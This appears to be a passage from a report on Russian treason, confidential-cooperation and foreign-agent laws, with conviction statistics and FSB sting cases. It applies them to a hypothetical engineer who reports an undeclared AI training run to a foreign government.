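| Form of treason | Must the information be a state secret? | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
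| Espionage | Not always | Wartime provision added in 2022 |
| Passing on state secrets | Yes | Widened in 2012 |
| Siding with an enemy | No; the offender need not pass on any information | Added in 2022, widened at the end of 2024 |
| Financial, material, advisory or "other assistance" against Russia's security | No | Widened in 2012 |

Article 276 defines espionage separately and also applies to foreigners. *Treason and espionage*, an article by the Russian prison-service lawyer Antonov that predates the 2012 changes, divides espionage into two kinds. One is collecting, stealing or passing on state secrets for a foreign recipient. The other is collecting or passing on any other information on the instructions of a foreign intelligence service, for use against Russia's security. In July 2022, Federal Law 260-FZ added a third kind, which is giving a wartime enemy information that it could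 use against Russian forces.

A citizen commits the second form, passing on state secrets, by giving a foreign recipient a secret learned at work. The recipient doesn't have to be a spy agency, and the citizen doesn't have to intend to harm Russia.

"Other assistance" is the broadest form. The Neya notice lists sending money, photographing military sites, giving advice and hiding foreign agents as examples. Antonov thought even feeding a foreign agent might count. The assistance must support activity "directed against the security of the Russian Federation", but no law defines that phrase, according to *Object of high treason and its significance for the qualification of crimes* (Mikhailov, 2024). Mikhailov, who works at a legal research institute attached to the Russian government, argues that it covers economic security, scientific and technological development and even traditional moral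 values. Courts don't have to follow his reading, but if they did, it would be hard to name an important national interest that falls outside the article.

Mikhailov does accept two limits. The citizen must have given or planned to give help to a foreign recipient, and must have acted intentionally. But a volunteer can commit treason even if nobody asked for the help.

### How the definition widened

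Russia's treason law, as written in 1996, covered espionage, revealing state secrets and other help with "hostile activity" that damaged Russia's external security. The FSB drafted a broader version, and the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, approved it by 375 votes to 2, according to Radio Free Europe's *Russian Duma Widens Definition Of Treason*. It became law on 12 November 2012. The new text dropped the words "hostile" and "external", and named financial, material and advisory help. Previously, only people who held a secret because of their official position could be guilty of revealing it, but the 2012 version added secrets learned through work, through study or in "other cases", according to Re: Russia, a project that analyses Russian politics.

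Prosecutors hardly used the wider wording for a decade. First Department, a group of Russian lawyers who specialise in treason cases, told Re: Russia that prosecutors first relied on it against the opposition politician Vladimir Kara-Murza. A court sentenced him to 25 years in April 2023 on treason and other charges. Years of disuse may therefore give people little protection from prosecution under a broad law.

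In July 2022, Law 260-FZ added "siding with an enemy" to the definition of treason, which at first meant joining forces fighting Russia. It also created the lesser crime of confidential cooperation with foreigners. On 28 April 2023, shortly after Kara-Murza's sentence, President Vladimir Putin signed the law that allows life imprisonment for treason (Interfax, *Putin signs bill on life imprisonment for treason, tougher punishment for sabotage*).

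A bill that the Duma took up in December 2024 is the latest to widen the law. Siding with an enemy now includes voluntarily taking part in the work of an enemy's authorities, companies or other organisations, if that work is knowingly directed against Russia's security. An enemy is a state or organisation "directly opposing" Russia in an armed conflict. That seems to mean Ukraine, but Meduza's *Widening the net* warned that officials could also apply the term to NATO countries that arm Ukraine. Vasily Piskaryov, a senior Duma member, was already saying that applying for a NATO civil society grant could be treason.

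### Scientists whose institute had cleared their work

The arrests of scientists who study hypersonic flight, at more than five times the speed of sound, show how unclear it can be what counts as a state secret. The FSB arrested 11 of these scientists between 2015 and the end of 2023. Three worked at the Institute of Theoretical and Applied Mechanics in Novosibirsk, including its director, Alexander Shiplyuk.

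Their colleagues protested in a 2023 open letter that the institute's own experts had checked the papers and talks for restricted information and found none. They said any article or report could now lead to a treason charge, and that they "simply do not understand how they can continue to do their work". In 2024 courts still sentenced Shiplyuk to 15 years and his colleague Anatoly Maslov to 14. Another physicist, Golubkin, had already received a 12-year sentence at the age of 71.

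An institute can clear a paper and still be wrong about what is secret, partly because Russia doesn't publish all of its secrecy rules. The defence ministry's order on which military information is classified is itself classified, according to Re: Russia. The courts heard these cases in secret, so outsiders can't check whether the scientists revealed anything sensitive or whether everything was public, as claimed. Ivan Pavlov, the lawyer who founded First Department, links the arrests to Putin's boast that Russia leads the world in hypersonic technology, because the security service is expected to find people stealing technology that valuable.

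Such suspicion extends beyond weapons research and beyond people who have shared research. A court sentenced Gennady Kravtsov, an engineer who had sent his CV to Sweden, to 14 years for treason, though an appeal reduced this to six. In 2022, the FSB arrested the physicist Dmitry Kolker, who had stage-four cancer, in a Novosibirsk hospital. Officers flew him to a Moscow prison, and he died three days after his arrest.

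### How many people Russia convicts

Treason cases used to be rare. Team 29, First Department's predecessor, found that courts convicted about 100 people of treason and espionage between 1997 and 2017. In 2023, prosecutors sent 70 cases to court, 63 for treason and seven for confidential cooperation. All 37 verdicts that year were guilty, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s 2023 Treason Cases Hit Record High* (2023). JURIST's *Russia opens unprecedented number of treason cases in 2023* reports that another 28 cases were pending from earlier years.

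The numbers have grown quickly since. In the two columns below, the Supreme Court's figures cover only treason, while First Department's later counts also include espionage, confidential cooperation and a newer crime of helping an enemy.

| Year | Treason convictions (Supreme Court) | Treason and related convictions (First Department) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 14 | – |
| 2022 | 16 | – |
| 2023 | 39 | 37, counted before the year ended |
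| 2024 | 145 | At least 385 |
| 2025 | 219 | 478 |
| First half of 2026 | – | 284 |

The official figures for 2023 to 2025 come from The Insider's *Russia’s Supreme Court reports 460% increase in treason convictions over two years*. First Department's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from NeMoskva (2026). First Department revises its totals as it finds more cases. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Nearly 800 Russians charged with treason since start of war in Ukraine* (2024) reported 359 prison sentences for 2024, and The Insider reported 468 convictions for 2025.

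Adding the official 2025 figures for espionage and cooperation with foreigners to those for treason gives only 262, so the different definitions don't explain the whole gap. Pavlov believes that someone in the presidential administration decided to halve the published numbers because they were embarrassing. According to The New Times' *In Russia, 115 people were convicted of treason in half a year* (2025), the official data leave out courts in the occupied parts of Ukraine. That omission would explain at least part of the gap. The judicial authorities have since taken their statistics offline, which makes both explanations harder to check.

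Courts convicted 57 people in May 2026, the most in any month since the current criminal code took effect in 1997, according to *Number of ‘high treason’ and ‘espionage’ cases this year exceeds total for* (2026) by Memorial, a Russian human rights group. The average sentence in the first half of the year was close to 16 years, and two defendants received life. Memorial adds that the authorities have not disclosed the names of almost three-quarters of those convicted.

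"Siding with an enemy", rather than selling secrets, accounted for 59 per cent of treason cases between February 2022 and December 2024, according to *Treason*, a 2026 report by the European Union's asylum agency. Typical defendants had tried to join the Ukrainian army or set fire to a recruitment office. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often the FSB catches employees who leak technical records, but better evidence of what happens after an arrest. Pavlov told the agency that the last known acquittal for treason was in 1999. Parliament ended jury trials for treason in 2008, and since the full-scale invasion the average trial has lasted less than two months.

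Those convicted include at least one technology executive, Ilya Sachkov, who ran a cybersecurity company and received 14 years. No publicly known defendant appears to be an AI company employee, but so many names are hidden that there could be one.

### The promise of release

A note to Article 275 requires officials to release a traitor from criminal liability if the person helped prevent further harm to Russia's interests, either by reporting voluntarily and in time or in some other way, and if their actions involved no other crime. The wording predates the 2012 widening of the article, and Law 260-FZ repeated it unchanged in 2022.

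Russia's law is more generous on paper than China's discretionary leniency, because it entitles anyone who meets its conditions to release. But Antonov found that the conditions are vague enough to leave officials with almost unlimited discretion.

"Voluntary" means that offenders report of their own free will. "In time" is harder to define. Antonov cites a view that the report must come before the treason has become systematic and caused serious, irreparable damage. Offenders only have to help prevent harm, even if the harm still occurs.

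The meaning of "further harm" depends on what the offender did. If someone has copied secret files but not sent them, returning the files can prevent all of the harm, but little may be left to prevent once a foreign government has them. Antonov gives the example of a traitor who reveals the identity of a Russian agent abroad. A quick confession might still give Moscow time to get the agent out. If the traitor has given a foreign state the design of a new weapon, a confession cannot undo the disclosure, although the traitor can still expose the recruiter.

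Antonov's main worry was that the note was too lenient. He imagined an official who sells secrets until he is rich enough, agrees with his foreign partners on what to confess, and then reports himself. Read literally, the note would require his release. Antonov proposed also requiring offenders to repair the damage they caused, but the legislature has not added that condition.

### Whether officials keep the promise

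No official count of people released under the note appears to be public. Pavlov says investigators have dropped some treason cases, but a dropped case isn't necessarily a reward for reporting. They closed the well-known case against Svetlana Davydova, for example, because they found no crime.

The available totals suggest that release is uncommon once the FSB has opened a case. Current Time (2026), a Russian-language broadcaster, quoted the head of First Department as saying that the FSB opened more than 1,500 cases of treason and related crimes between February 2022 and June 2026. First Department's figures for roughly the same period add up to about 1,300 convictions. That leaves about 200 cases or slightly more, many of which must still be under investigation or awaiting trial. The calculation is rough because one case can have several defendants. It also omits anyone the FSB forgave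 without opening a case, which is probably when a prompt report would help most.

In the first half of 2022, the FSB often gave people who had sent money to Ukraine only a warning talk, according to Memorial's *Враги, а не преступники* (2026) ("Enemies, not criminals"). But people could still be prosecuted later for donations made in that period. An IT specialist gave $500 to a Ukrainian foundation in late February 2022, and after he returned from abroad, a court sentenced him to 15 years in August 2025.

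People who confess after arrest may also benefit. Re: Russia infers from regional cases that defendants receive shorter sentences if they admit guilt, accept a state-appointed lawyer and keep quiet. It also said, in an analysis of cases up to 2023, that wartime courts had stopped giving sentences below the legal minimum. However, official figures for 2025 show that 29 people convicted of treason received between five and 10 years, which is below that minimum. Some of them were probably minors or people convicted only of preparing treason, so the figure doesn't show how much a confession shortens a sentence.

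FSB officers may also have little incentive to let an offender go. Re: Russia argues that the service treats arrests as a target to meet, and that a conviction helps an officer's record more than a release does. This is an outside interpretation of a secretive organisation, but it is consistent with the steep rise in convictions.

### Payment for tips and the duty to report

Russia has no known equivalent of China's published payment scale for tips about spies. Its law on operational-search activity, which governs covert police and security work, allows agencies to pay people who help them solve crimes, but sets no rates. The FSB may well pay privately for tips about espionage.

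The FSB has at least considered a public reward scheme for tips about terrorism. The Moscow Times' *FSB to Start Paying Informers* described a draft order offering cash for terrorists' addresses and passport details, or for information that helped to prevent an attack. The draft didn't mention spies or specify amounts, and the FSB would pay only if its budget allowed.

The FSB offers people approached by foreign services safety from prosecution if they report it. Four days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, its Moscow branch asked residents to report contacts with anyone Ukrainian intelligence might be using. It called such reports and cooperation "the only way to avoid criminal penalty", according to Interfax's *FSB Moscow branch asks to report contacts with persons who might be* (2022). This offer is also a threat, and it gives people already in contact with foreigners a strong reason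 to come forward, but bystanders gain nothing from it.

Bystanders also have no general legal duty to report treason. Since 2016, Article 205.6 of the Criminal Code has punished people who fail to report certain terrorist crimes. Lopashenko's *Alarming Results of the Criminal Legislation Reform in 2025* (2026) reports that a law of 21 April 2025 added sabotage to the list. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, according to The New Times' *The State Duma plans to introduce real terms for refusal to inform* (2025). The bill's sponsors complained that some citizens were hiding attempts to recruit them, which delayed warnings of explosions and arson. Lopashenko, a criminal lawyer in Saratov, accepts the sponsors' reasoning but doubts that the state has any basis for making people inform on others.

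At the end of 2025, treason was still not on the list of crimes that people must report. The omission matters less when prosecutors combine treason with terrorism, as they did for 71 of the 170 defendants in the second quarter of 2026. A person would have to report a friend's plan to burn down a recruitment office on Ukraine's behalf, but not a colleague seen copying a company's computer logs.

### The engineer in Moscow

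Suppose the engineer works for an AI company in Moscow and sends a foreign government records of an undeclared training run. As in China, the engineer's legal position depends first on who ordered the run.

If an engineer works on a secret project ordered by the government, the project's records are probably state secrets that the engineer learned at work. Sending them abroad is then treason, and prosecutors don't have to show that the recipient meant to harm Russia. Even copying the files to send them would be espionage, because the definition includes collecting secrets for a foreign recipient.

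If the company hid the run for commercial reasons, the records may not be classified. Prosecutors would then probably charge the engineer with "other assistance", and would have to show that the foreign government was acting against Russia's security. The engineer could reasonably reply that checking an agreement Russia had signed makes everyone safer, including Russians. But on Mikhailov's broad reading, prosecutors could answer that sanctions, or an order to stop the run, would damage the country's economy and technology. If the court agreed with them, the minimum sentence would be 12 years, the same as for passing on a state secret.

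Russia's Article 275 doesn't require payment, so refusing the reward wouldn't prevent a treason charge. The article covers spy agencies, foreign ministries and international treaty bodies alike, so choosing a different recipient wouldn't help either, though it might help a little in China. If a spy agency gave the instructions, prosecutors could also treat handing over unclassified records as espionage.

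An engineer who has contacted the foreign government but sent nothing might face a charge of preparing treason or of confidential cooperation. Memorial reports that prosecutors increasingly upgrade confidential cooperation cases to treason. The best time to report is before sending anything, because the evidence is still in Russia and the engineer can hand it over. The FSB may already know about the contact, since the "foreign official" might be one of its officers.

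Once the engineer has handed over the records, the claim to release becomes much weaker, because the other parties to the agreement would have their proof and Moscow couldn't take it back. The engineer could still tell the FSB exactly what had leaked, which would help the government prepare its denial, and could identify the people who had made contact. Officials would decide whether this prevented "further harm", and they might be unwilling to be generous if the agreement was already collapsing.

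The requirement that there be no other crime could also exclude the engineer. Training records may be commercial secrets, and in June 2025 Russia raised the penalties for the more serious offences involving such secrets. A second offence could rule out release from liability if the requirement is read strictly, though on a milder reading the engineer would escape the treason charge and face only the lesser case.

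Leaving the country first isn't a simple alternative. Russians with access to state secrets can face limits on foreign travel, and since 2022 knowingly leaving in breach of those limits has been punishable by up to three years in prison. An engineer without such access could travel more freely but could still be arrested on returning, as the IT specialist was.

A colleague who only suspects the engineer has no published reward to claim and no duty under Article 205.6 to call the FSB. But a colleague who helped to copy the files could, like the engineer, face at least 12 years in prison. Whichever of the two confesses first has the better chance of release, because there may be little further harm for the second to prevent.

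## Russia's law on confidential cooperation and FSB sting operations

Article 275.1 of Russia's Criminal Code punishes confidential cooperation with a foreign government with three to eight years in prison. A person who has agreed to help but has sent nothing may be guilty. The sentence is much shorter than for treason, but prosecutors have much less to prove. Russian courts have convicted people even in cases where they acknowledged in their verdicts that the "foreign official" was an FSB officer.

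### What the law prohibits

Article 275.1 applies to Russian citizens who set up and maintain secret cooperation with a representative of a foreign state, or of a foreign or international organisation. It applies only if they intend to help with activity they know is directed against Russia's security. The state news agency TASS described the bill as punishing cooperation with foreign intelligence services, but the text covers any foreign organisation.

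Law 260-FZ, which created the crime, doesn't define "confidential" or "cooperation". It lists the offences that count as activity against Russia's security, but only for the separate crime of public incitement. *On Some Aspects of the Criminal Law Policy*, a Russian legal paper that generally supports the 2022 changes, criticises them for using terms that depend on officials' judgement.

| | Confidential cooperation (Article 275.1) | Treason (Article 275) |
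|---|---|---|
| What the citizen does | Sets up and maintains a secret relationship | Spies, passes on state secrets, sides with an enemy or gives other assistance |
| Prison sentence | Three to eight years | 12 to 20 years, or life |
| Main condition for release after reporting in time | The citizen has done nothing to carry out the foreign contact's task | The citizen has helped to prevent further harm |

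A court can add a fine of up to a million roubles and confiscate whatever the person earned from the crime. Three judges hear the case without a jury.

Article 275.1 took effect on 14 July 2022, the date given in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Come to your senses* (2023). *Article 275.1 of the Criminal Code*, from ateo.digital, incorrectly gives December 2022. President Putin signed the law on 14 July, and it took effect on its official publication that day, except for two paragraphs about internet equipment, which took effect in January 2023. The FSB arrested its first suspect under the article in October 2022, which rules out a December start.

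### Mediazona's investigation

In September 2025, the independent Russian news outlet Mediazona examined three years of prosecutions in *Treason‑lite* (2025). It counted 101 cases that had reached court and 82 convictions. Of the 101 cases, 56 were from 2024 and 35 from roughly the first eight months of 2025, which leaves about 10 for 2022 and 2023. Courts hear these cases in secret and almost never publish the verdicts, and one court's spokesperson refused to confirm a defendant's name. Mediazona therefore worked from the documents it could obtain.

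The defendants included construction workers, bank employees, journalists, lawyers and soldiers. Most had allegedly contacted Ukrainian intelligence, Ukrainian bloggers or the Free Russia Legion, a unit of Russians in the Ukrainian army. But Russian Life's *FSB's New Treason Trap* (2025) mentions others who contacted the Latvian embassy or a Norwegian consulate. The authorities even arrested a St Petersburg businessman for wanting to work "confidentially" with China, a country friendly to Russia.

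The foreign partner doesn't have to be a government. Nika Novak, a journalist in the Siberian city of Chita, was sentenced to four years in prison for working with the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. The court also confiscated the 500,000 roubles she had earned.

Mediazona said that "at least some" cases involved undercover officers, but did not count them. Yevgeny Smirnov, a lawyer at First Department, believes that more than half follow a script in which officers pose online as allies of people who oppose the war. *Majority of Treason Cases in Russia Result of Provocations by FSB* (Goble, 2026) reports a similar claim by Smirnov about treason convictions since 2022. He sees more of these cases than most people, but as a defence lawyer he may see a disproportionate number of stings. Outsiders can't check his estimate while the trials remain secret.

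### Convictions for a promise

A Russian citizen can commit the crime of confidential cooperation without passing on any information. According to one verdict that Mediazona quotes, the law "only requires the establishment and maintenance" of contact and the citizen's "consent to cooperate".

A recent case is similar to the engineer's situation. Lenta.ru (2026) reported that in October 2026 a court sentenced a man from Yekaterinburg to three years for promising Ukraine's security service, the SBU, information about scientists and their work. Infox.ru reported that he admitted the correspondence but denied wanting to harm Russia, and that he was also fined 300,000 roubles. Three years is the minimum sentence under Article 275.1.

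If the person sends something, the charge depends largely on how sensitive the FSB considers it. Mediazona gives the example of a photograph of a tank, which might lead to a charge of confidential cooperation, but could lead to one of treason if it included coordinates. The FSB relies on secret expert opinions that the defence cannot answer with its own. Officials can also change the charge later. They first accused Maria Bontsler, a lawyer in Kaliningrad, of confidential cooperation, then reclassified the same acts as treason near the end of the investigation, according to Memorial's *Politically motivated prosecutions of lawyers in Russia*.

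These changes may explain why the lesser charge has become rare. According to The Insider (2026), 110 people were convicted of treason and related crimes in the first quarter of 2026, 99 of them for treason and only four for confidential cooperation. The engineer therefore can't count on the lighter sentence.

### The first arrest

Pavel Pishchulin, a factory worker in Penza, south-east of Moscow, had worked for the prison service and had a suspended sentence for incitement to extremism. By his own account, he got drunk on 27 March 2022, upset about the invasion of Ukraine, and called the SBU. Nobody answered, but the local FSB noticed the call.

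In April a man who said he was an SBU officer called Pishchulin. They corresponded for a couple of weeks before the man blocked him. On 4 June another supposed SBU officer called from a Ukrainian number, and Pishchulin gave him an email address. According to the verdict, the second man was Biryuzov, an FSB officer working undercover.

Pishchulin told Biryuzov that he had sent photographs of number plates near the FSB building to the earlier caller. In September he promised a detailed plan to end the war by destroying "Putin's organised crime group". When the replies stopped, he wrote again on 11 October to say that he knew how to bring down the government. Officers detained him six days later.

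Pishchulin's trial began in February 2024. Prosecutors left out his messages to the first caller because they predated the law. The court treated his correspondence with Biryuzov as an attempt at confidential cooperation and sentenced him to five years. Pishchulin now claims that he suspected a sting and was testing Biryuzov. That may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the urgent message he sent after Biryuzov had stopped writing.

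### From first contact to arrest

Memorial's *Fraudsters from the FSB* (2025) examines 33 war-related prosecutions in which the group considers entrapment very likely. Roughly half involved treason charges. One defendant was Veronika Netunaeva, a legal consultant for the city government of Uglich, north of Moscow, who had criticised the war on social media.

In spring 2023 a man calling himself Yakov wrote to her on WhatsApp. He said he was a Ukrainian soldier in Kyiv and had read one of her posts. In other cases the target made contact first, by calling a Ukrainian number or answering what looked like a recruitment page. In May 2023 the Russian news project SOTA found about ten fake Telegram accounts that claimed to recruit for the Free Russia Legion or a similar unit, and traced some of them to St Petersburg and Yekaterinburg. In 2024 activists found copies of the units' websites at the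 top of the results on Yandex, Russia's leading search engine.

Yakov discussed the war with Netunaeva and offered her a reward. Other targets were promised money or help leaving Russia. Memorial suspects that officers offer money partly so that prosecutors can portray the target as greedy.

The supposed Ukrainians also tell targets, unprompted, how their help will be used, which gives prosecutors evidence of the target's purpose. A man calling himself Platon asked Valentina Tagirova, an evacuee from eastern Ukraine, to photograph a square in Samara. She didn't ask why, but he told her the photo was for an arson attack.

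Yakov then asked whether Netunaeva knew anyone who would plant explosives, and she said no. Next he asked for photographs and coordinates of the local hydroelectric station for a drone attack. She sent them but refused the money. FSB officers recorded her visits to the site. At her trial, she said that she had suspected a sting and wanted to find out, and that the information was public anyway.

Officers arrested her at work in July 2023, and a court sentenced her to six years for helping to prepare a terrorist act. Memorial says prosecutions like hers usually rest on a confession made just after arrest, and that beatings and torture of men detained on terrorism charges are "practically certain". The group knows of no sting case in which a court rejected such a confession.

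The court did not acknowledge that Yakov was an FSB officer. Memorial infers it partly because his telephone number also appears in the case of another woman in the same region, to whom a supposed SBU officer had written. This is not proof, since a real Ukrainian recruiter could have used one number for both women. But investigators did not try to find out who owned the number, which is odd if they thought they had found a Ukrainian agent.

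Backing out may not help the target. Yaroslav Kobzev, a construction worker, answered an online offer of money to burn down a building. He told Mediazona that he wrote the next day to say he would do nothing. He still received nine years for confidential cooperation and preparing a terrorist act. Article 275.1 releases people from criminal liability if they report the contact to the authorities, but doesn't mention those who only break it off.

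### The argument over entrapment

The FSB is responding to a real threat. Ukrainian intelligence recruits Russians online, and people the authorities link to it have carried out killings and sabotage. In April 2025, the head of the FSB said that over three years officers had detained more than 2,500 young people under the influence of Ukrainian nationalists and international terrorist groups (Soldatov and Borogan, 2026, *Russia: The Price of 'Treason'*). An officer who poses as a recruiter may catch volunteers before they find a real one. Soldatov and Borogan also describe a television film, made with FSB support and shown in February 2026, that warned young Russians not even to talk to recruiters.

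Other countries run stings too. Jonathan Toebbe, an American navy engineer, offered submarine secrets to a foreign government before the FBI became involved. FBI officers then posed as that government's representatives, and the FBI arrested him in 2021.

Russian law similarly allows "operational experiments" but forbids officers to incite, persuade or encourage anyone, directly or indirectly, to break the law. In Pishchulin's case, the court ruled that he had not been entrapped because the security services "already had information about his involvement" in seeking contact with the SBU. This reasoning has some merit, since he had called the SBU before anyone approached him. But the call went unanswered, and confidential cooperation was not yet a crime when he made it.

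The court's position is weaker in the case of Ivan Tolpygin, from Oryol. He had searched online for a Ukrainian project that helps Russian soldiers surrender because he was afraid of being sent to fight. At the end of 2023 a man calling himself Timur wrote to him, and Tolpygin sent photographs of government and industrial sites and some publicly available medical books, according to Memorial's *Ivan Tolpygin is a political prisoner*. The verdict states that Tolpygin "was unaware" that Timur was taking part in an FSB operational experiment, according to Meduza's *FSB agents impersonating Ukrainians online to entrap anti-war Russians* (2024).

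Smirnov argues that the FSB provoked this crime instead of preventing one. He adds that Tolpygin could at most have attempted to cooperate with a foreign state, since he never dealt with a foreigner. The original charge was attempted cooperation, but it was changed to the completed crime when the case reached court. Tolpygin received a four-year sentence and a fine of 500,000 roubles in July 2024, and lost his appeal that October.

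Prosecutors have obtained much longer sentences in similar circumstances. In July 2026 the court press service in the southern region of Krasnodar announced that a man had been sentenced to 15 and a half years for treason after sending information about an enlistment office and industrial sites to a supposed SBU officer. The press service said the recipient actually worked for the FSB, according to *На 15,5 лет за шпионаж осужден житель Смоленской области*, a report by Maksimova (2026) for the state news site Vesti.

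Other courts have ignored signs of entrapment. In Tagirova's trial, a witness said that an FSB officer had told him the evening before that an arrest would take place. At that point, Platon had not yet told Tagirova where to leave the materials for the fire, but the judges did not ask how the FSB already knew there would be an arrest.

### Why an honest offer becomes harder to believe

The FSB could use the same methods to imitate a foreign reward offer for evidence of a hidden training run. It would need a copied website, a foreign telephone number and an officer to answer messages. The FSB isn't publicly known to have forged such an offer, but the fake recruitment sites show that it could do so with few resources.

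The foreign government would struggle to prove that its offer was real. The FSB can copy anything that government publishes, including its logo, terms and reward. Publicly naming people it had paid would build trust but also expose them. A genuine reward office has to ask for evidence before it pays, and an FSB officer posing as one would ask for the same evidence to build a case.

Fear of fake offers could also make employees report genuine ones. An engineer who thinks a private message may come from the FSB has a strong reason to report it to the FSB at once. If the message is genuine, the FSB learns how the foreign programme approaches people and can make its next imitation more convincing.

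The cooperative programme that Baker and colleagues propose would partly avoid this problem, because employees would know that the inspectors were genuine.

In the Chinese cases described earlier, the authorities said the approaches came from real foreign agents. This is weak evidence that the MSS avoids sting operations, because the ministry chooses which cases to publicise. China's Criminal Procedure Law lets investigators conceal their identity but forbids them to induce others to commit crimes, much as Russian law does. An engineer in Hangzhou therefore has reason to wonder whether an offer is genuine, though only the Russian cases include verdicts that confirm a sting.

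### Whether the engineer's first message is a crime

If the engineer in Moscow writes to a foreign reward office only to ask how the programme works, that should not be a crime, because the message contains no agreement to help. The message could still attract the FSB's attention, as Pishchulin's unanswered call did.

If the engineer offers proof of the training run in a first message and nobody replies, the crime is probably incomplete, because Article 275.1 requires the person to set up *and* maintain a relationship. Prosecutors could charge an attempt, which Russian law punishes with at most three-quarters of the maximum sentence, or six years here. But courts have not always been so careful. Memorial describes how Aleksandr Fomenko wrote to the Free Russia Legion. Some of his messages never arrived because he got the address wrong, and others apparently went to FSB officers. The court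 convicted him of treason and of taking part in a terrorist organisation.

If the office replies, the crime may be complete as soon as the engineer agrees to send the records. The engineer could argue, as against a treason charge, that checking the agreement doesn't threaten Russia. An undercover officer could undermine that defence by mentioning that the evidence will bring sanctions on Russia and seeing whether the engineer carries on.

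The engineer could still avoid criminal liability under Article 275.1 by promptly reporting the contact to the FSB before starting to carry out the request. Copying the records would probably rule that out. Sending them could lead to a treason charge and at least 12 years in prison, even if the only recipient was an FSB officer.

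## Russia's foreign-agent laws and the ban on helping foreign bodies

A Russian who passes unclassified information to foreigners isn't necessarily guilty of treason or confidential cooperation, because prosecutors usually have to link the act to a threat to Russia's security. Two other laws cover some of the remaining cases. Law 255-FZ lets the Justice Ministry register people as foreign agents, which bars them from many jobs and exposes their finances. Article 284.3 of the Criminal Code makes it a crime to help carry out certain decisions of foreign and international bodies.

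### Who counts as a foreign agent

President Putin signed Law 255-FZ on 14 July 2022, the same day as the law on confidential cooperation. Law 255-FZ took effect on 1 December and replaced separate rules introduced from 2012 onward. It defines a foreign agent as anyone who "has received support and/or is under foreign influence in other forms" and who also carries out one of several listed activities. The quotation is from *On Control over Activities of Persons Under Foreign Influence* (2022), an English translation by ICNL, a non-profit law centre.

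The ministry can list companies, informal groups and individuals of any nationality. State bodies and state-controlled companies are exempt, as are registered parties and religious organisations. The ministry therefore can't list a state-controlled AI company, but it can list the company's engineers as individuals.

Law 255-FZ defines "support" as money, property, or organisational, scientific or other help, and sets no minimum sum. "Influence" is wider and includes persuasion. It can come from a foreign state, an international organisation, any foreign citizen, or a Russian who has taken money from one of them. An engineer who answered a foreign reward offer but refused the money might still have acted under foreign influence, since an advertisement is a form of persuasion.

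The ministry relies heavily on this wider test. A deputy justice minister said that only 4 per cent of those listed in 2025 had received foreign funding, according to Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma tightens rules for ‘foreign agents’* (2026). That is about nine of the 178 individuals and 37 organisations listed that year. The ministry has listed more than 1,200 in total since the register began.

Four of the activities matter most here:

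- political activity, which includes trying to influence state policy on defence, foreign affairs or economic development;
- deliberately collecting military or military-technical information that foreigners could use against Russia's security;
- publishing material for the general public, or helping to create it;
- since April 2025, helping to carry out decisions of foreign state bodies, or of international organisations that Russia doesn't belong to, if the decisions are directed against Russia's security.

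An engineer who privately sends a foreign ministry the dates and size of a training run doesn't fit neatly under any of these. Officials could call it political activity if the engineer hoped to make Moscow stop the run. Giving the story to a newspaper fits much more clearly, because that is helping to create published material. Russia's Justice Ministry has mostly used the law against people who speak in public. *Foreign agents*, a report by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), counts 327 journalists and media outlets among those listed by October 2025.

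### The FSB's list of unclassified subjects

The FSB decides which military and technical information counts under the second activity. It published a list of 60 subjects in autumn 2021. A revised list took effect on 1 December 2022 and seems to be the latest version. None of the subjects is a state secret.

Most items on the FSB's list of non-classified information that could make someone a "foreign agent" concern the armed forces, such as their size, location, weapons and morale, or forecasts of Russia's strategic situation. Current Time's *Non-Classified Information That Could Make You A 'Foreign Agent' In Russia* reports that the 2021 list also covered the finances and priority programmes of Roscosmos, the state space corporation, and the "problems" that hold it back. The revised list added troop movements, military construction in progress and the organisations that transport weapons,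 according to Meduza's *FSB expands list of non-classified information* (2022).

Neither account mentions AI, computing or data centres, and the only research spending they mention is Roscosmos's, so a hidden training run at a commercial company probably falls outside the list. A run that trains a model to guide weapons might fall under one of the items on arms. The FSB could also add AI by amending its own order, if it could describe the subject as military or military-technical.

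Some lawyers believe the list binds only members of the security services, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia bans public discussions of army strategy, troop morale, mobilization* (2022). That seems inconsistent with the law, which applies the list to anyone who collects such information. Fyodor Kravchenko, a media lawyer, told the rights group OVD-Info (2021) that a conscript could break the rules by telling his family in a group chat that someone had stolen his foot wraps. He expected officials to enforce the rules selectively, against investigative journalists and opposition figures.

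Within days of its publication, the list led Soldiers' Mothers of St Petersburg, a group that helped conscripts, to stop collecting reports of abuse in the army. No one had yet used the list in a prosecution, but the group's head expected commanders to warn soldiers that talking to a listed person could bring a treason charge.

A separate law on FSB control over science and technology took effect on 1 September 2025. The defence ministry, foreign ministry and law enforcement agencies had their own projects excluded, which left the FSB with civilian work, according to The New Times' *Today, the law on FSB control over science, education, and technologies* (2025).

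### What listing does to an engineer

People who intend to act as foreign agents must apply for listing before they start. For example, an engineer who planned to collect information for foreigners would have to tell the Justice Ministry first. Few people apply voluntarily. The Moscow Times (2025) reports that organisations originally had to register themselves, and that the ministry began registering them itself when most refused. The ministry must now list an undeclared agent within 10 working days of discovering them, and has another five to notify them. The person can challenge the decision in court.

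A person listed as a foreign agent must label published material and official letters as coming from a foreign agent, and must report their activities twice a year and their foreign income every quarter. Someone who has taken a foreign reward must therefore either declare the payment, which gives the state evidence for a treason case, or commit an offence by hiding it.

Several of the bans would damage an AI career. Foreign agents can't hold state posts, teach in state universities, receive state funding or bid for state contracts. They can't operate or protect important parts of Russia's critical information infrastructure, and they can be refused access to state secrets because of their status. Their income from property, royalties, interest and dividends has to go into a special rouble account, which they generally can't draw on until the ministry removes them from the register.

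The ministry can remove someone from the register if they return the foreign funds to the source within three months of being listed and have had no other foreign help. But removal doesn't protect an engineer from prosecution for what they were paid to do.

Parliament keeps adding to these rules. Under a law passed in June 2026, banks must supply a foreign agent's account details within three working days of a request, and someone whose application for removal from the register fails must usually wait a year to try again. The banking rules take effect in December 2026, 180 days after publication, according to ICNL's *Amendments to Russia's Foreign Agents Legislation*. In July the Duma approved restrictions on foreign agents and others who evade a criminal or administrative penalty by staying abroad. The radio station Govorit Moskva reported that these include asset freezes and limits on banking,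 consular and notarial services. An unpaid fine can be enough to trigger the restrictions, if it was for one of the offences the law covers.

### Article 330.1

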